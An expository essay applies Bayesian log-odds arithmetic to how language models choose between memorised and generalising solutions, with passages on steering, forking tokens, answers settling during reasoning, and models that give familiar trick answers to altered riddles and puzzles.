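Park and colleagues found that a weighted average of the four algorithms reproduced a network's forecasts almost perfectly. The weights changed during training. With 64 chains, the network first relied on the frequencies of single states, then switched to counting pairs, and after about 1,000 steps began to shift towards the stored chains. During this shift, its forecasts for new chains got worse while its training loss kept improving. The researchers predicted this decline using weights fitted only to sequences from training chains.

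When the network's embeddings were four times as wide, pair counting needed 16 times as many chains to win. Park and colleagues see no reason a wider network would be unable to count pairs, so they conclude that it memorises sooner. But their averages describe the network's outputs, so a good fit does not show that the network contains four separate mechanisms.

### Fit against complexity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, ask why training favours one predictor over another, and answer by applying Bayes' rule a second time. At the lower level, the memorising predictor M and the generalising predictor G each weigh tasks using the examples in the prompt. At the upper level, the network weighs M and G themselves, using the training data S:

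forecast = p(M|S) × M's forecast + p(G|S) × G's forecast.

In this model, training sets the upper-level weights, which are the same for every prompt. Editing a prompt can change the posteriors over tasks inside M and G, but it can't move weight from one predictor to the other.

The prior for each predictor is proportional to 2^(−K^β). K is the predictor's complexity, defined as the length in bits of the shortest program that implements it, and β controls how heavily the network penalises complexity. Nobody can compute K exactly, so Wurgaft and colleagues compressed the code and data for each predictor and used the smallest result. The memorising predictor has to store every task, so its K increases as the pool grows.

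The training data favour M, because it fits the training tasks better. Let ΔL be G's average loss on training sequences minus M's, and let N be the number of training steps. The log odds of M over G are then

η = γN^(1−α) ΔL − (K_M^β − K_G^β) log 2.

The constants α, β and γ describe how the network learns, and the researchers estimated them from its predictions. The weight on M is 1/(1 + e^(−η)).

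Early in training, N is small, so the complexity penalty dominates and the network generalises. The evidence for M grows with every step, while the penalty stays the same. In a hypothetical case where the evidence term is 0.1√N and the penalty is 10, the weight on M is 0.7% after 2,500 steps, 50% after 10,000 and 99.3% after 22,500. Generalisation can therefore fade even if the data don't change, because the accumulated evidence eventually outweighs the penalty on the more complicated solution.

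Setting η to zero gives the training time at which the two predictors tie:

N* = [(K_M^β − K_G^β) log 2 / (γΔL)]^(1/(1−α)).

A larger pool delays the tie because it takes more bits to store and because it resembles the full distribution more closely, which shrinks M's advantage in loss. The exponent is greater than one, so the delay can grow faster than the pool. Wurgaft and colleagues confirmed this in networks trained to predict draws from urns of coloured balls, although the last two measured times departed from the formula.

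They tested the model on the urns, on linear regression and on a classification task, in 72 combinations of task, network width, prompt length and task dimension. Each fit used three free parameters and a subset of the training conditions, and the model also predicted the network's forecasts under the conditions left out. For regression, it explained 97% of the variance on average. For classification, its average agreement with the network was 0.92, and for urns, the average rank correlation was 0.97. The estimated weights on M correlated at 0.98 or more with a separate measure of how close the network was to each predictor.

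Three parameters leave little room to fit arbitrary results, so this is strong evidence for the trade-off, but it is weaker evidence that training follows Bayes' rule. An exact Bayesian would count the evidence from every sequence in full, so the evidence term would grow in proportion to N. Wurgaft and colleagues need a slower rate, N^(1−α), based on the observation that loss falls as a power of the amount of data. They describe the result as approximately Bayesian, given this inefficient use of data and a preference for simple solutions. Fitting wider networks also required a smaller β, so the prior depends partly on the network's size.

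The researchers have so far applied the model only to cases where two predictors explain nearly all the behaviour, and they fitted it to sequences from training tasks. A language model reading a riddle may have many more candidate predictors, and nobody can list them or compress them to measure their complexity.

Wurgaft and colleagues also dispute Raventós and colleagues' report that, for pools above the threshold, more training only improved generalisation. They found that networks kept drifting slowly towards memorisation even with many urns. According to the formula, this drift stops only if M's advantage in loss disappears.

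### Two circuits and two thresholds

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) examined networks trained on the Markov chain task. They replaced the signal along one internal connection at a time with its average value and measured how much the forecast changed. The connections that mattered formed a different circuit for each of the four algorithms.

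The network generalises from pairs using an induction head. One attention layer marks each state with the state before it, so the next layer can average everything that has followed the current state so far. The network memorises using what Gibson and colleagues call a task recognition head. The first layer turns each pair of neighbouring states into a list of numbers, the second attention layer averages these lists into a task vector, and the last feed-forward part combines the task vector with the current state to make a forecast. Averaging over pairs suits Bayes' rule because the log likelihood of a chain is a sum with one term for each pair.

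Decoding tests suggested that the task vector holds the posterior over training chains rather than the observed pair frequencies. The researchers also took the task vector from a sequence generated by one chain and inserted it while the network was processing a sequence from another. The network then forecast with the first chain's probabilities. This goes further than the regression evidence of Shai and colleagues because it shows that the network uses the vector to forecast. But the experiment swapped one well-identified chain for another. A test of Bayesian weighting would also set the vector to an intermediate posterior, such as 70% for one chain and 30% for another, and check that the forecast mixes their probabilities in that proportion.

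Gibson and colleagues found that whether a network memorises or generalises depends on two thresholds in the number of chains. With fewer than about 94 chains, the network memorises without ever forming an induction head. With more, the induction head forms first, but the network may memorise later. Above roughly 7,000 chains, they expect it to generalise permanently. They could not observe permanence directly, so they estimated this threshold from how quickly the time to memorisation increased with the number of chains. Extrapolating the fraction of chains that networks memorised gave a similar estimate of about 5,000.

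The lower threshold results from a race. Suppose that the forecast is a mixture,

ϑ × (induction circuit) + (1 − ϑ) × (memorising circuit).

Training raises ϑ whenever the induction circuit gives the correct next state a higher probability than the competing circuit does. Each circuit receives a correction proportional to its share of the mixture, so the leading circuit also learns faster. A small early advantage can therefore decide which circuit dominates, even if the other would eventually have been better. Training on more chains slows memorisation but hardly affects how long the induction head takes to form.

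To test this, the researchers slowed the learning of the induction circuit's first step without changing what the network could compute. The threshold roughly doubled. This is hard to reconcile with a strictly Bayesian choice between solutions, because the prior over functions and the training data had not changed, and a posterior does not depend on how fast a circuit is learned. Wurgaft and colleagues could refit their constants to the slower network, but the constants would then describe how fast the competing solutions are learned relative to each other.

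The upper threshold seems to depend on capacity. In a simplified version of the memorising circuit, removing one hidden layer from the part that decodes the task vector lowered the threshold tenfold. Under both accounts, larger networks should memorise more, so the effect of size does not favour either one.

### Does training sample from a posterior?

These experiments all compare a few solutions that the researchers had identified in advance. Mingard and colleagues tested the stronger claim that gradient training samples whole functions from the posterior over randomly weighted networks. They used a network that had to tell whether handwritten digits in images were odd or even.

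They trained the network on 10,000 images until it made no mistakes on them, then recorded its answers on 100 test images. They repeated this a million times from different random weights. They treated each pattern of 100 answers as a different function, which gives about 10^30 possible functions. Waiting for random networks to fit all 10,000 images by chance was impractical, so they approximated the posterior with a Gaussian process, which describes random networks exactly in the limit of infinite width, and drew a million samples from it.

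The two methods mostly found the same functions. The 913 functions that appeared in both samples accounted for 97.7% of the training runs and 99.96% of the posterior samples. A few tens of functions made up 90% of the probability under either method. The two methods' probabilities for each of these functions usually agreed to within a factor of ten, and were many orders of magnitude above the average for all possible functions. Mingard and colleagues found similar correlations for pictures of clothing, film reviews and radar data, and with several variants of gradient descent.

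Their explanation is that a function produced by many settings of the weights occupies a large volume of weight space, so a path downhill from a random start is more likely to reach it. If volumes differ by many orders of magnitude, these differences matter more than the details of the path. The match should then be poorer when the volumes are more similar, as it was when the researchers randomised 20% of the training labels. The functions common to both samples still made up 99.3% of the posterior samples, but only 24.3% of the training runs. The trained networks misclassified 13.4% of test images, compared with 5.8% for the posterior samples.

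A factor of ten is small compared with 10^30, but it is large if two solutions are nearly tied, because it shifts the log odds by 2.3 and turns even odds into 10 to 1. The test is also weaker evidence about whole functions than it may seem. Mingard and colleagues found that errors on different test images were nearly independent, so much of the agreement may come from both methods finding the same few images difficult. Training choices mattered too. With one optimiser, increasing the batch size from 32 to 512 raised the average error from 1.13% to 2.67%, although the posterior does not depend on batch size.

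Theory only partly supports the idea that training chooses among solutions in a Bayesian way. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) shows that gradient descent with a constant learning rate moves towards an optimum and then wanders around it, and that with suitable settings this wandering can approximate a posterior. According to *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017), the correspondence would be exact if the noise from small batches were equally strong everywhere and in every direction, but in real networks it is not. Most of Mingard and colleagues' runs also stopped at the first perfect score on the training set, before any such wandering could settle into a stable pattern, so their results need another explanation, such as the one based on volume.

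### Why simple solutions take up more room

Singular learning theory describes this volume mathematically. If a network does not use one of its units, the weights leading into that unit can take any value without affecting the output. A function that needs fewer units therefore corresponds to more settings of the weights. Around a given solution, the volume of weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly as ε^λ, where λ is called the learning coefficient. If every direction away from the solution raises the loss in the ordinary quadratic way, λ is half the number of weights. Directions that leave the loss unchanged make it smaller. With n training examples, a region with loss L has a posterior weight of roughly

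exp(−nL) × n^(−λ).

The log odds of a complicated solution B over a simple solution A are then n(L_A − L_B) − (λ_B − λ_A) log n. If B has a loss of 0.49 and a λ of 100, while A has a loss of 0.50 and a λ of 10, A is more probable until n reaches about 104,000. This closely resembles the trade-off in Wurgaft and colleagues' model, but here the complexity penalty comes from the shape of the loss and needs no assumption about program length.

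*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) applies the theory to the regression task of Raventós and colleagues, where some transformers approach ridge regression during training and then move away from it. Measurements of the trained networks' complexity supported the predicted trade-off. The paper acknowledges that no results establish that deep learning in general progresses this way. It borrows the theory from Bayesian inference, where the relevant quantity is the number of examples, not training steps. Wurgaft and colleagues note that the paper's analysis is only qualitative.

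*SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, a forum post, accepts the Bayesian picture but doubts that the formula fits real networks. The formula holds when the data become unlimited while the number of weights stays fixed, and real networks have so many weights that they may never come near this limit. The formula also requires some directions to be exactly flat, and almost any small imperfection removes exact flatness. In trained weight matrices, the strengths of different directions decline gradually, with no clear gap between those that matter and those that don't. The post argues that the theory therefore gets even the leading behaviour wrong in a simple model of compressing such a matrix. It still values the measurements made in the theory's name, because most of them don't depend on the formula.

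The posterior that training is supposed to match is also difficult to obtain. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) used hundreds of specialised processors to run Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which is certain to sample the true posterior if it runs for long enough. Another forum post, *This paper claims to sample the Bayesian posterior of NN training*, disputes that it did. Separate runs agreed well on the networks' predictions, but the distributions of some individual weights differed greatly between runs. The post suggests that the sampler jumped between regions without spending more time in the larger ones, and so sampled complicated solutions too often. If this conjecture is right, a mismatch between trained networks and the sampled posterior could be due to sampling error.

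For language models, researchers have not attempted the full comparison. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, studied a transformer with only 3 million weights and already considered sampling its whole posterior infeasible. They sampled near the trained weights w* instead, from a distribution proportional to

exp(−nβL(w) − γ|w − w*|²/2),

where β scales the influence of the data and the γ term keeps the samples close to w*. (Neither constant is related to those in Wurgaft and colleagues' model.) The samples show how parts of the network respond to changes in the data, and they helped identify its induction circuit. They cannot show how probable the solution at w* was compared with solutions elsewhere, which is what the claim about training concerns. Mingard and colleagues could estimate that by training a small network up to a million times, whereas a developer may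 train a large language model only once.

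## How a small edit can tip the balance between two solutions

With only two candidate solutions, Bayes' rule reduces to addition. Call the familiar reading of an input A and the altered reading B. Dividing B's posterior by A's cancels the rescaling step:

p(B|x) / p(A|x) = [p(B) / p(A)] × [p(x|B) / p(x|A)]

The log odds of B over A equal the log of the prior odds plus the log of the Bayes factor, using natural logarithms. Zero means a tie, and a negative value means A leads.

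An edit that turns the input x into x′ changes the likelihoods but not the priors, so

new log odds = old log odds + log K,

where K is the Bayes factor of the edit:

K = [p(x′|B) / p(x|B)] ÷ [p(x′|A) / p(x|A)].

If an edit makes the text ten times as probable under B and a tenth as probable under A, K is 100. Changing the weekday in the cowboy riddle has both effects. The formula does not include the number of words changed, so changing one word can shift the odds more than changing a paragraph. If A was more probable before the edit, B becomes more probable only if log K is larger than A's margin.

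### A lead of 99 to 1

Suppose that the familiar reading leads by 99 to 1 and that each reading leads to its own answer. The log odds of the altered reading are then −log 99, or about −4.60. Converting log odds back to a probability uses

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−log odds)).

Three invented edits, all favouring the altered reading, have these effects:

| Bayes factor of the edit | New log odds | Probability of the altered reading | Top answer |
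|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | −4.60 | 0.01 | Familiar |
| 50 | −0.68 | 0.34 | Familiar |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.50 | Altered |
| 200 | 0.70 | 0.67 | Altered |

The probability rises gradually, so if the model drew its answers at random according to these probabilities, the altered answer would appear in about 34, 50 and 67 of every 100 responses to the three edited texts. Many tests instead use greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable option. The altered answer then never appears after the first edit and always appears after the second or third. Bayes factors of 98 and 100 give probabilities of 0.497 and 0.503, a difference too small to notice in random draws, but it reverses the greedy answer.

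The same evidence also changes a probability more when the two solutions are nearly tied. The slope of the probability p against the log odds is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a tie and about 0.01 when p is 0.01. An edit with a Bayes factor of 2 in favor of the altered reading would raise that reading's probability from 1% to 2% in this example, but from 50% to 67% at a tie.

Whether an edit flips the answer therefore depends as much on the margin beforehand as on the edit itself. Suppose one solution leads another by 99 to 1, and independent hints favor the weaker one, each with a Bayes factor of 2. Six hints multiply its odds by 64, which is not enough to overturn the lead, but a seventh raises the multiplier to 128 and puts it ahead. Someone who saw only the top answer might credit the seventh hint with the whole change, although it was no stronger than the others.

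With more than two candidate readings, the most probable reading may not give the most probable answer. If one reading has 40% of the posterior and two others have 30% each but agree on a different answer, that answer has a probability of 60%. An edit can then change which reading is most probable without changing the answer.

### Examples and steering on one scale

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) tests this arithmetic on a language model by varying the evidence in controlled steps. It uses yes-or-no questions about personas, meaning characters with a particular outlook. Each question asks whether the model would make a given statement. The prompt contains N such questions with the persona's answers, followed by a new question. The two candidate solutions are to answer as the persona would or as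 the model normally does.

The researchers also changed the model's internal activity directly, using a method called activation steering. They recorded one layer's activity when the text ended with the persona's answer and when it ended with the opposite answer. They then subtracted the average for the opposite answer from the average for the persona's answer, which gave a list of numbers called a steering vector. Adding this vector, multiplied by a number m, to the layer's activity pushes the model towards the persona if m is positive and away from it if m is negative.

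Their model of the combined effect is

log odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α).

The constant b is the log prior odds of the persona, and a measures how strongly steering works. The last term is the log Bayes factor of the examples. As in Wurgaft and colleagues' model of training, it grows more slowly than N because loss falls roughly as a power of the amount of data, here the number of examples. Summing A/n^α over the first N examples gives about AN^(1−α)/(1 − α), and γ stands for A/(1 − α). An ideal Bayesian might also discount later examples if it expected them to repeat earlier ones, but the researchers took the discount from measured learning curves, not from such an expectation.

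The steering term rests on the assumption that the log odds are a weighted sum of the numbers in the layer. If so, adding m copies of a fixed vector changes the log odds by an amount that is proportional to m and does not depend on the prompt. Bigelow and colleagues therefore interpret this as a change to the prior. But a fixed piece of extra evidence would have the same effect on the sum, so both interpretations fit the data equally well.

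Setting the log odds to zero gives the number of examples at which the two candidates tie:

N* = [−(a·m + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α)).

If b = −4.6, which is again a lead of 99 to 1, and γ and α have the invented values 1 and 0.5, the two candidates tie at about 21 examples without steering. The persona's probability is 17% after nine examples, 35% after 16 and 80% after 36. Steering that adds 1.6 to the log odds moves the tie to nine examples. With no examples, this steering raises the persona's probability only from 1% to 5%, but with 16 examples it raises it from 35% to 73%. The effects of examples and steering add on the log-odds scale, so a small amount of steering can change the probability a lot when the examples have already brought the candidates close together.

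Bigelow and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, on five personas. For each persona, they fitted the four constants to average probabilities at 25 prompt lengths and 29 steering strengths. They left out a few neighbouring steering strengths at a time and used the rest to predict the model's behaviour there. Predicted and actual behaviour correlated at r = 0.98 on average, and predicted and measured crossovers N* correlated at r = 0.97. For two other models of similar size, the correlations were 0.98 and 0.97 for behaviour, and 0.91 and 0.97 for the crossover.

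Steering can't work just by making the word "yes" more likely. The persona's answer is "yes" to half of the questions and "no" to the other half, so the same vector has to raise the probability of different words on different questions. This is better evidence about the model's internal activity than a probe could provide, because the researchers changed that activity and predicted the effect on the answers.

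It is weaker evidence that the model follows Bayes' rule. The equation has the same form as logistic regression, a standard statistical method for predicting a yes or no from a weighted sum, so another process that added the two influences in this way would fit equally well. The researchers estimated the prior from the behaviour it was meant to explain and did not measure it separately. Every example in a prompt agreed with the persona, so the researchers did not test whether contrary examples subtract the right amount.

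Averaging also limits what these results can show about the effect of one small edit. Each data point is an average over 100 prompts with different examples and questions. If the probability of the persona's answer were near zero for half of these prompts and near one for the other half, the average would be about 0.5. The average curve can therefore be smooth even if the probability changes abruptly at different points in individual prompts.

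Most of the tests used models with 7 to 9 billion weights, although a Llama model with 70 billion also gave a correlation of 0.98 and needed only a few examples to adopt a persona. The equation fitted less well for personas that the model already tended towards (r = 0.87). It fitted well in a task with three labels (r = 0.96), but that task also compared just two candidates, the labels' usual meanings and a scrambled set. Nobody has yet tested the equation on an input with many competing readings.

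Very strong steering broke the pattern, and the probability of the persona's answer fell towards 50%, the level of guessing, even after many examples. One small model, phi-4-mini, showed no clear response to steering. In *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a small steering test on yes/no answers. Steering moved the log odds only slightly and rarely reversed the answer. This is consistent with the additive model, since small shifts should rarely flip answers when the margins are large, but it shows that steering can have little effect in practice.

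### When one early word settles the answer

In the persona tests, the answer is a single word. In a longer response, each word the model writes becomes part of the input for the next one, so an early choice can determine the words that follow. For example, a model asked to name the British head of state will probably name Queen Elizabeth if it first writes that the year is 2021, and King Charles if it first writes that it is 2024.

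The same arithmetic describes this. Let A and B now stand for two final answers, and suppose the model writes the word w. Then

new log odds = old log odds + log [p(w|B) / p(w|A)],

where p(w|B) is how often w comes next in those continuations that end in B. If the two answers are tied and a word comes next in 90% of the continuations that end in B but only 1% of those that end in A, writing it raises B's probability to 99%.

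This equation holds for any model that writes one word at a time, however it works inside, because it follows from the definition of conditional probability. For the same reason, the current probability of each final answer equals its expected probability after the next word (the martingale property). Sudden changes of this kind are therefore not evidence that a model weighs candidate solutions internally, but they do explain how a slight change in the probability of one early word can reverse a long answer.

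In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) looked for such words, which they call forking tokens, in the output of OpenAI's GPT-3.5. They had the model write one response by greedy decoding. At each position, they took every alternative token with a probability of at least 5% and had the model finish the text 30 times from that token. A second language model extracted the final answers. The researchers weighted these answers by the tokens' probabilities to forecast the final answer at every position, then used a statistical test to look for sudden changes in the forecast.

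In one case, the model first had to identify an American actress from her date of birth. Before it named her, the most common final answer among sampled responses was Robin Tunney, which was correct. Once it wrote "Mia", the predicted answer shifted sharply to Mia Sara, who was born on the same day of a different year. Confidence in the final answer rose from about 40% at the start of the response to almost 100% at the end. The greedy response was wrong even though the right answer was more common among the sampled responses. This can happen because greedy decoding picks the most probable next token, which may not lead to the answer with the highest total probability.

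In answering a physics question, the model wrote a formula that gives the correct answer, 8.9, but then gave 9.8 as the answer. For the token after the formula, it assigned a probability of 54% to "9" and 29% to "8". By the log-odds arithmetic, an edit that raised the odds of "8" relative to "9" by a factor of 1.9 would have made "8" the greedy choice.

Such changes were much more common in some tasks than in others. Bigelow and colleagues detected at least one in 63% of responses when the task was to join the last letters of four names, 43% for general knowledge questions, 7% for short stories and none for a puzzle about coin flips. These figures come from one model and about 30 questions per task. Some forks occurred at tokens with no obvious bearing on the answer. In one arithmetic problem, the likely result depended on whether the model opened a bracket for an aside. The equation still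 holds there, because the bracket was more common on the way to one result than the other, but it doesn't explain the connection.

Thirty samples also give noisy estimates, with a standard error of about nine percentage points when the true probability is 50%. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis on two models with 8 billion weights, using 200 samples per token or sentence, and 1,000 for two questions. Most of the jitter disappeared at the rate expected from sampling error. The remaining curves were flat or drifted slowly between a few sharp jumps, so most words hardly affected the outcome. The questions were all multiple-choice, and the responses were fairly short.

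A model can be uncertain about a token that is not a fork. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives the example of a choice between "company" and "company's", where either option leads to much the same text. Finding forks requires continuing the text from each alternative, which is why the analysis takes so much compute.

Li, Karan and Chen (2025), in *Blink of an eye*, give a general theory of why the stretch of text that decides the outcome can be so short. They treat a model's possible outputs as a mixture of groups, such as stories about cats and stories about dogs. Suppose someone deletes the end of a cat story and has the model rewrite it. If the first mention of the cat survives, the new ending will almost certainly be about a cat, and if it doesn't, the new ending may be about a dog. They prove that the outcome is settled in the stretch where the two groups become distinguishable,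 and that this stretch can be short even when the whole text is long.

One of their examples treats solving a maths problem as a walk along a line. A strong solver steps towards the solution with probability 0.5 + Δ and a weak one with probability 0.5 − Δ. The number of steps needed to tell them apart is roughly proportional to 1/Δ² and doesn't depend on the length of the walk. If Δ is 0.1, each step forward multiplies the odds in favour of the strong solver by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each step back divides them by 1.5. Moving from even odds to 99 to 1 then takes about 57 steps on average. If Δ is 0.4, the factor is 9 and about three steps are enough. The actress's first name resembles an extreme case, where a single step separates the groups almost completely.

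### Answers that change during reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. Several groups tracked the answer through the trace by cutting it off at different points and making the model answer immediately. These forced answers show what the model would answer if it stopped there, whereas the forecasts in the forking experiments show what it is likely to answer if it keeps writing. Forced answers can drift in a predictable direction without contradicting the definition of probability.

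Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, made models answer after every sentence they wrote. With Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, the answer changed in only 32% of queries overall, and the model wrote 760 more tokens on average after the last change. The rate varied widely between tasks. Before any smoothing, the answer changed at some point in 2% of queries that required choosing a software tool, 41% of multiple-choice questions and 81% of problems with a numerical answer.

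On numerical problems, the forced answer changed about seven times per trace, and three or four times it reverted within a few sentences. When Datta and colleagues ignored changes that did not last, fewer than two per trace remained. Two nearly tied answers would produce this pattern, because tiny shifts in the log odds would keep switching which one ranked first. The researchers recorded only the top answer, so their data can't confirm that the answers were nearly tied. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) makes a related distinction between a model being able to give the right answer at some point in its reasoning and that answer staying right afterwards.

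Measuring the log odds directly avoids this problem. Zhang and colleagues measured them at every token while Qwen3-4B worked through short templates, for example to decide whether the sum of four numbers was even. They counted an answer as settled once its probability exceeded 88% (log odds of 2) and it remained the more likely answer until the model stated it. On average, answers settled 17 to 31 tokens before they appeared in the text, though the gap was shorter in a version with stricter formatting. The log odds also settled early on wrong answers, so they indicate which answer the model will write, whether or not it is correct.

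Much larger models behave differently on easy and hard questions. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on the internal activity of DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion weights, to predict the model's final answer. On general knowledge questions, the probe assigned the final answer a probability of at least 90% throughout the reasoning trace in 215 of 522 cases. On graduate-level science questions, the probe's accuracy began near chance and rose gradually as the model reasoned.

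In one of their examples, a familiar reading competes with the correct one. The question was what a line of code prints in Python 3, but the line used Python 2 syntax. The probe first predicted the answer that would be right in Python 2, and its confidence rose to about 90% as the model went through the options. At the 38th step, the model noted the difference between the versions, and both its reasoning and the probe's prediction switched to another answer.

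The question had included the words "Python 3" from the start, so the switch required no new evidence. The reasoning gave the model a chance to use evidence it had underweighted. A Bayesian with unlimited computing power would have counted those words immediately and gained nothing from writing out its reasoning. The log-odds arithmetic gives the size of the change but doesn't explain why the evidence had so little effect at first.

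In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) report that a single sentence usually raises a model's confidence far more than any other. In one OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b, the largest rise within a trace was typically 4.6 times the next largest. This ratio suggests that some sentences shift the log odds much more than others. If every sentence raised the log odds by the same small amount, the probability could still seem to jump, because the slope p(1 − p) would make it change slowly near its starting and final levels and quickly in between. But its largest rises would then be similar in size.

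The deciding sentence came after 13% to 23% of the tokens in traces from Gemma 4, a Google model, and after 43% to 68% in those from gpt-oss-20b. Scalena and colleagues kept only traces in which reasoning had corrected the answer and raised confidence by at least 0.5, a choice that favours large jumps. When they altered a fifth of the numbers in the traces, the model kept its original answer in 61% of cases if the changes came before or in the deciding sentence, and in 95% if they came after it. The comparison is not quite even, because when the changes came after the deciding sentence, the model could still read the intact first part.

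A model can settle early on a wrong answer. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) examined wrong answers by Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that takes images and text as input. In 33.8% of them, the wrong option was ahead by the midpoint of the reasoning and stayed ahead to the end.

A flip in the final answer is therefore a poor measure of an edit's Bayes factor when the model writes at length. A slight change in the prompt can reverse an early word, and the rest of the response then follows that word. Comparing the answers in complete responses before and after the edit gives a better estimate, but it requires many responses. Near a tie, 30 responses to each version give a standard error of about 0.5 in the log Bayes factor, so an edit would need a factor of nearly 3 to be distinguishable from noise. When the familiar answer leads by 99 to 1, a set of 30 responses will contain no other answer about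 three times in four, so an edit could double the odds of the altered reading without changing the sampled answers.

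## Altered riddles and puzzles: when the familiar answer wins

Some edits should change the answer. A model that still brings up the horse in the altered cowboy riddle has failed to change its answer, and the Bayesian account has to explain why the new evidence had so little effect.

### Thirty riddles without their tricks

Fascendini and colleagues tested nine language models on all thirty pairs of riddles. Their prompt asked for one definitive answer and a one-sentence explanation. They collected ten responses to each version from every model, 5,400 in total. Another language model marked the responses, and its marks agreed closely with those of a person who checked 240 of them. On average, the models were right 84.9% of the time on genuine riddles and 50.7% on altered ones.

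| Model | Correct on genuine riddles | Correct on altered riddles | Genuine riddles recalled almost word for word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3% | 47.0% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3% | 46.1% | 27% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% | 30% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.0% | 39.3% | 30% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% | 10% |
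| Qwen3.5 397B | 73.5% | 50.7% | 3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.4% | 50.4% | 10% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro mostly switched to the plain reading of altered riddles, using a trick interpretation in about 3% of its responses, whereas every other model did so in more than a third. Of all the wrong answers to altered riddles, 90.8% relied on a trick that the question no longer called for. The marking was fairly lenient. Any answer that made logical sense counted as correct, even one saying that a cowboy who arrived on Sunday and left on Monday had a horse called Sunday. Stricter marking gave the same overall pattern.

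In Fascendini and colleagues' study, trick interpretations fell from 82.7% of responses on genuine riddles to 49.7% on altered ones. Their regression estimates an average shift towards the literal reading of 2.93 in log odds, which multiplies the odds of that reading by about 19. These figures suggest that the models gave the altered words some weight, but often too little to overcome the familiar reading. This is a weaker claim than the study's conclusion that the models do not evaluate a problem's content to decide whether it needs a trick.

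The researchers also gave 100 adults at Princeton University six questions each, three genuine and three altered. People showed the reverse pattern, correctly answering 50.5% of the genuine riddles and 80.5% of the altered ones. But the researchers discarded answers from people who already knew the riddle, while the models had probably seen many of the riddles and their solutions in training. In Bayesian terms, the people lacked the strong prior that the edit has to overcome. It would be fairer to teach people the genuine riddles first and test them on the altered ones later.

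### A strong prior or simple retrieval

To measure each model's recall of the riddles, Fascendini and colleagues gave it the first 40% of the words of each genuine riddle and asked for the rest, word for word. An increase of one standard deviation in recall multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.43 for the genuine riddle and by 0.76 for its altered version. For example, an accuracy of 85% on genuine riddles would rise to 89%, and an accuracy of 50% on altered ones would fall to 43%.

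A Bayesian model would show both effects. The more often a riddle occurs in the training data, the larger the lead its familiar reading has. That lead helps the model answer the genuine riddle, but the edit has to overcome it in the altered one. In the earlier example of a 99-to-1 lead, the familiar answer was still more probable after an edit with a Bayes factor of 50.

Simple retrieval would also produce both effects. A program could answer each question by finding the most similar stored riddle and returning its stored answer. The more riddles it had stored, the better it would do on genuine riddles and the worse on altered ones, even though it weighs no hypotheses. The memory test therefore cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

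Memory alone also doesn't determine whether a model fails. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43% of the riddles almost exactly, but their accuracy on altered riddles was 34.6% and 86.0%. Both the Bayesian and the retrieval explanations need an extra assumption to fit these results. For the Bayesian explanation, it could be that the models have similar priors but Gemini has learned a better likelihood for the changed words. For retrieval, it could be that Gemini checks a stored answer against the question before giving it.

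In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) provide a useful control by making small edits to 97 well-known puzzles so that the answers become obvious. In one puzzle, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour? They can't, and proving it takes some work. The edited version has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so every purple one can meet a yellow one, leaving all the chameleons maroon.

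Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 93.8% of the original puzzles and 62.9% of the easy versions. GPT-4o fell from 75.3% to 19.6%. The researchers then rewrote 64 of the easy puzzles with the same logic in a new setting, such as football fans who switch teams. All nine models in this comparison did better on the rewritten puzzles than on the easy ones that resembled the originals. GPT-4o improved from 33% to 52% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 55% to 66%. The models could often follow the same logic in other words, so resemblance to a known puzzle caused some of the errors.

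The same problem can occur even when the answer is correct. OpenAI's o1 correctly answered yes to the easy chameleon puzzle, but it adapted the proof for the original puzzle and missed the simple pairing.

Rewriting a puzzle doesn't separate the two explanations either, because it makes the text both less probable under the familiar reading and less similar to anything stored. A better test would compare two edits of the same size, only one of which changes the correct answer, and the chameleon puzzle allows this. Each meeting lowers two of the colour counts by one and raises the third by two, so the difference between any two counts keeps the same remainder when divided by three. All the chameleons can end up the same colour only if two of the starting counts leave the same remainder. Changing 13 to 15 satisfies this condition, but changing 13 to 16 does not. A program that retrieves the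 closest puzzle would answer no in both cases, while a model that weighs the evidence properly should change its answer to yes only in the first.

### When the edit looks like a mistake

A defender of the Bayesian account could also reply that people make mistakes when they copy out puzzles. Suppose a well-known puzzle is 1,000 times as common as a deliberate variation on it, and one copy in 50 contains a slip that produces the same text as the variation. The odds are then 20 to 1 that someone who wrote that text meant the original. The familiar answer would be a reasonable guess at what the writer wanted, even though it is wrong for the question as written.

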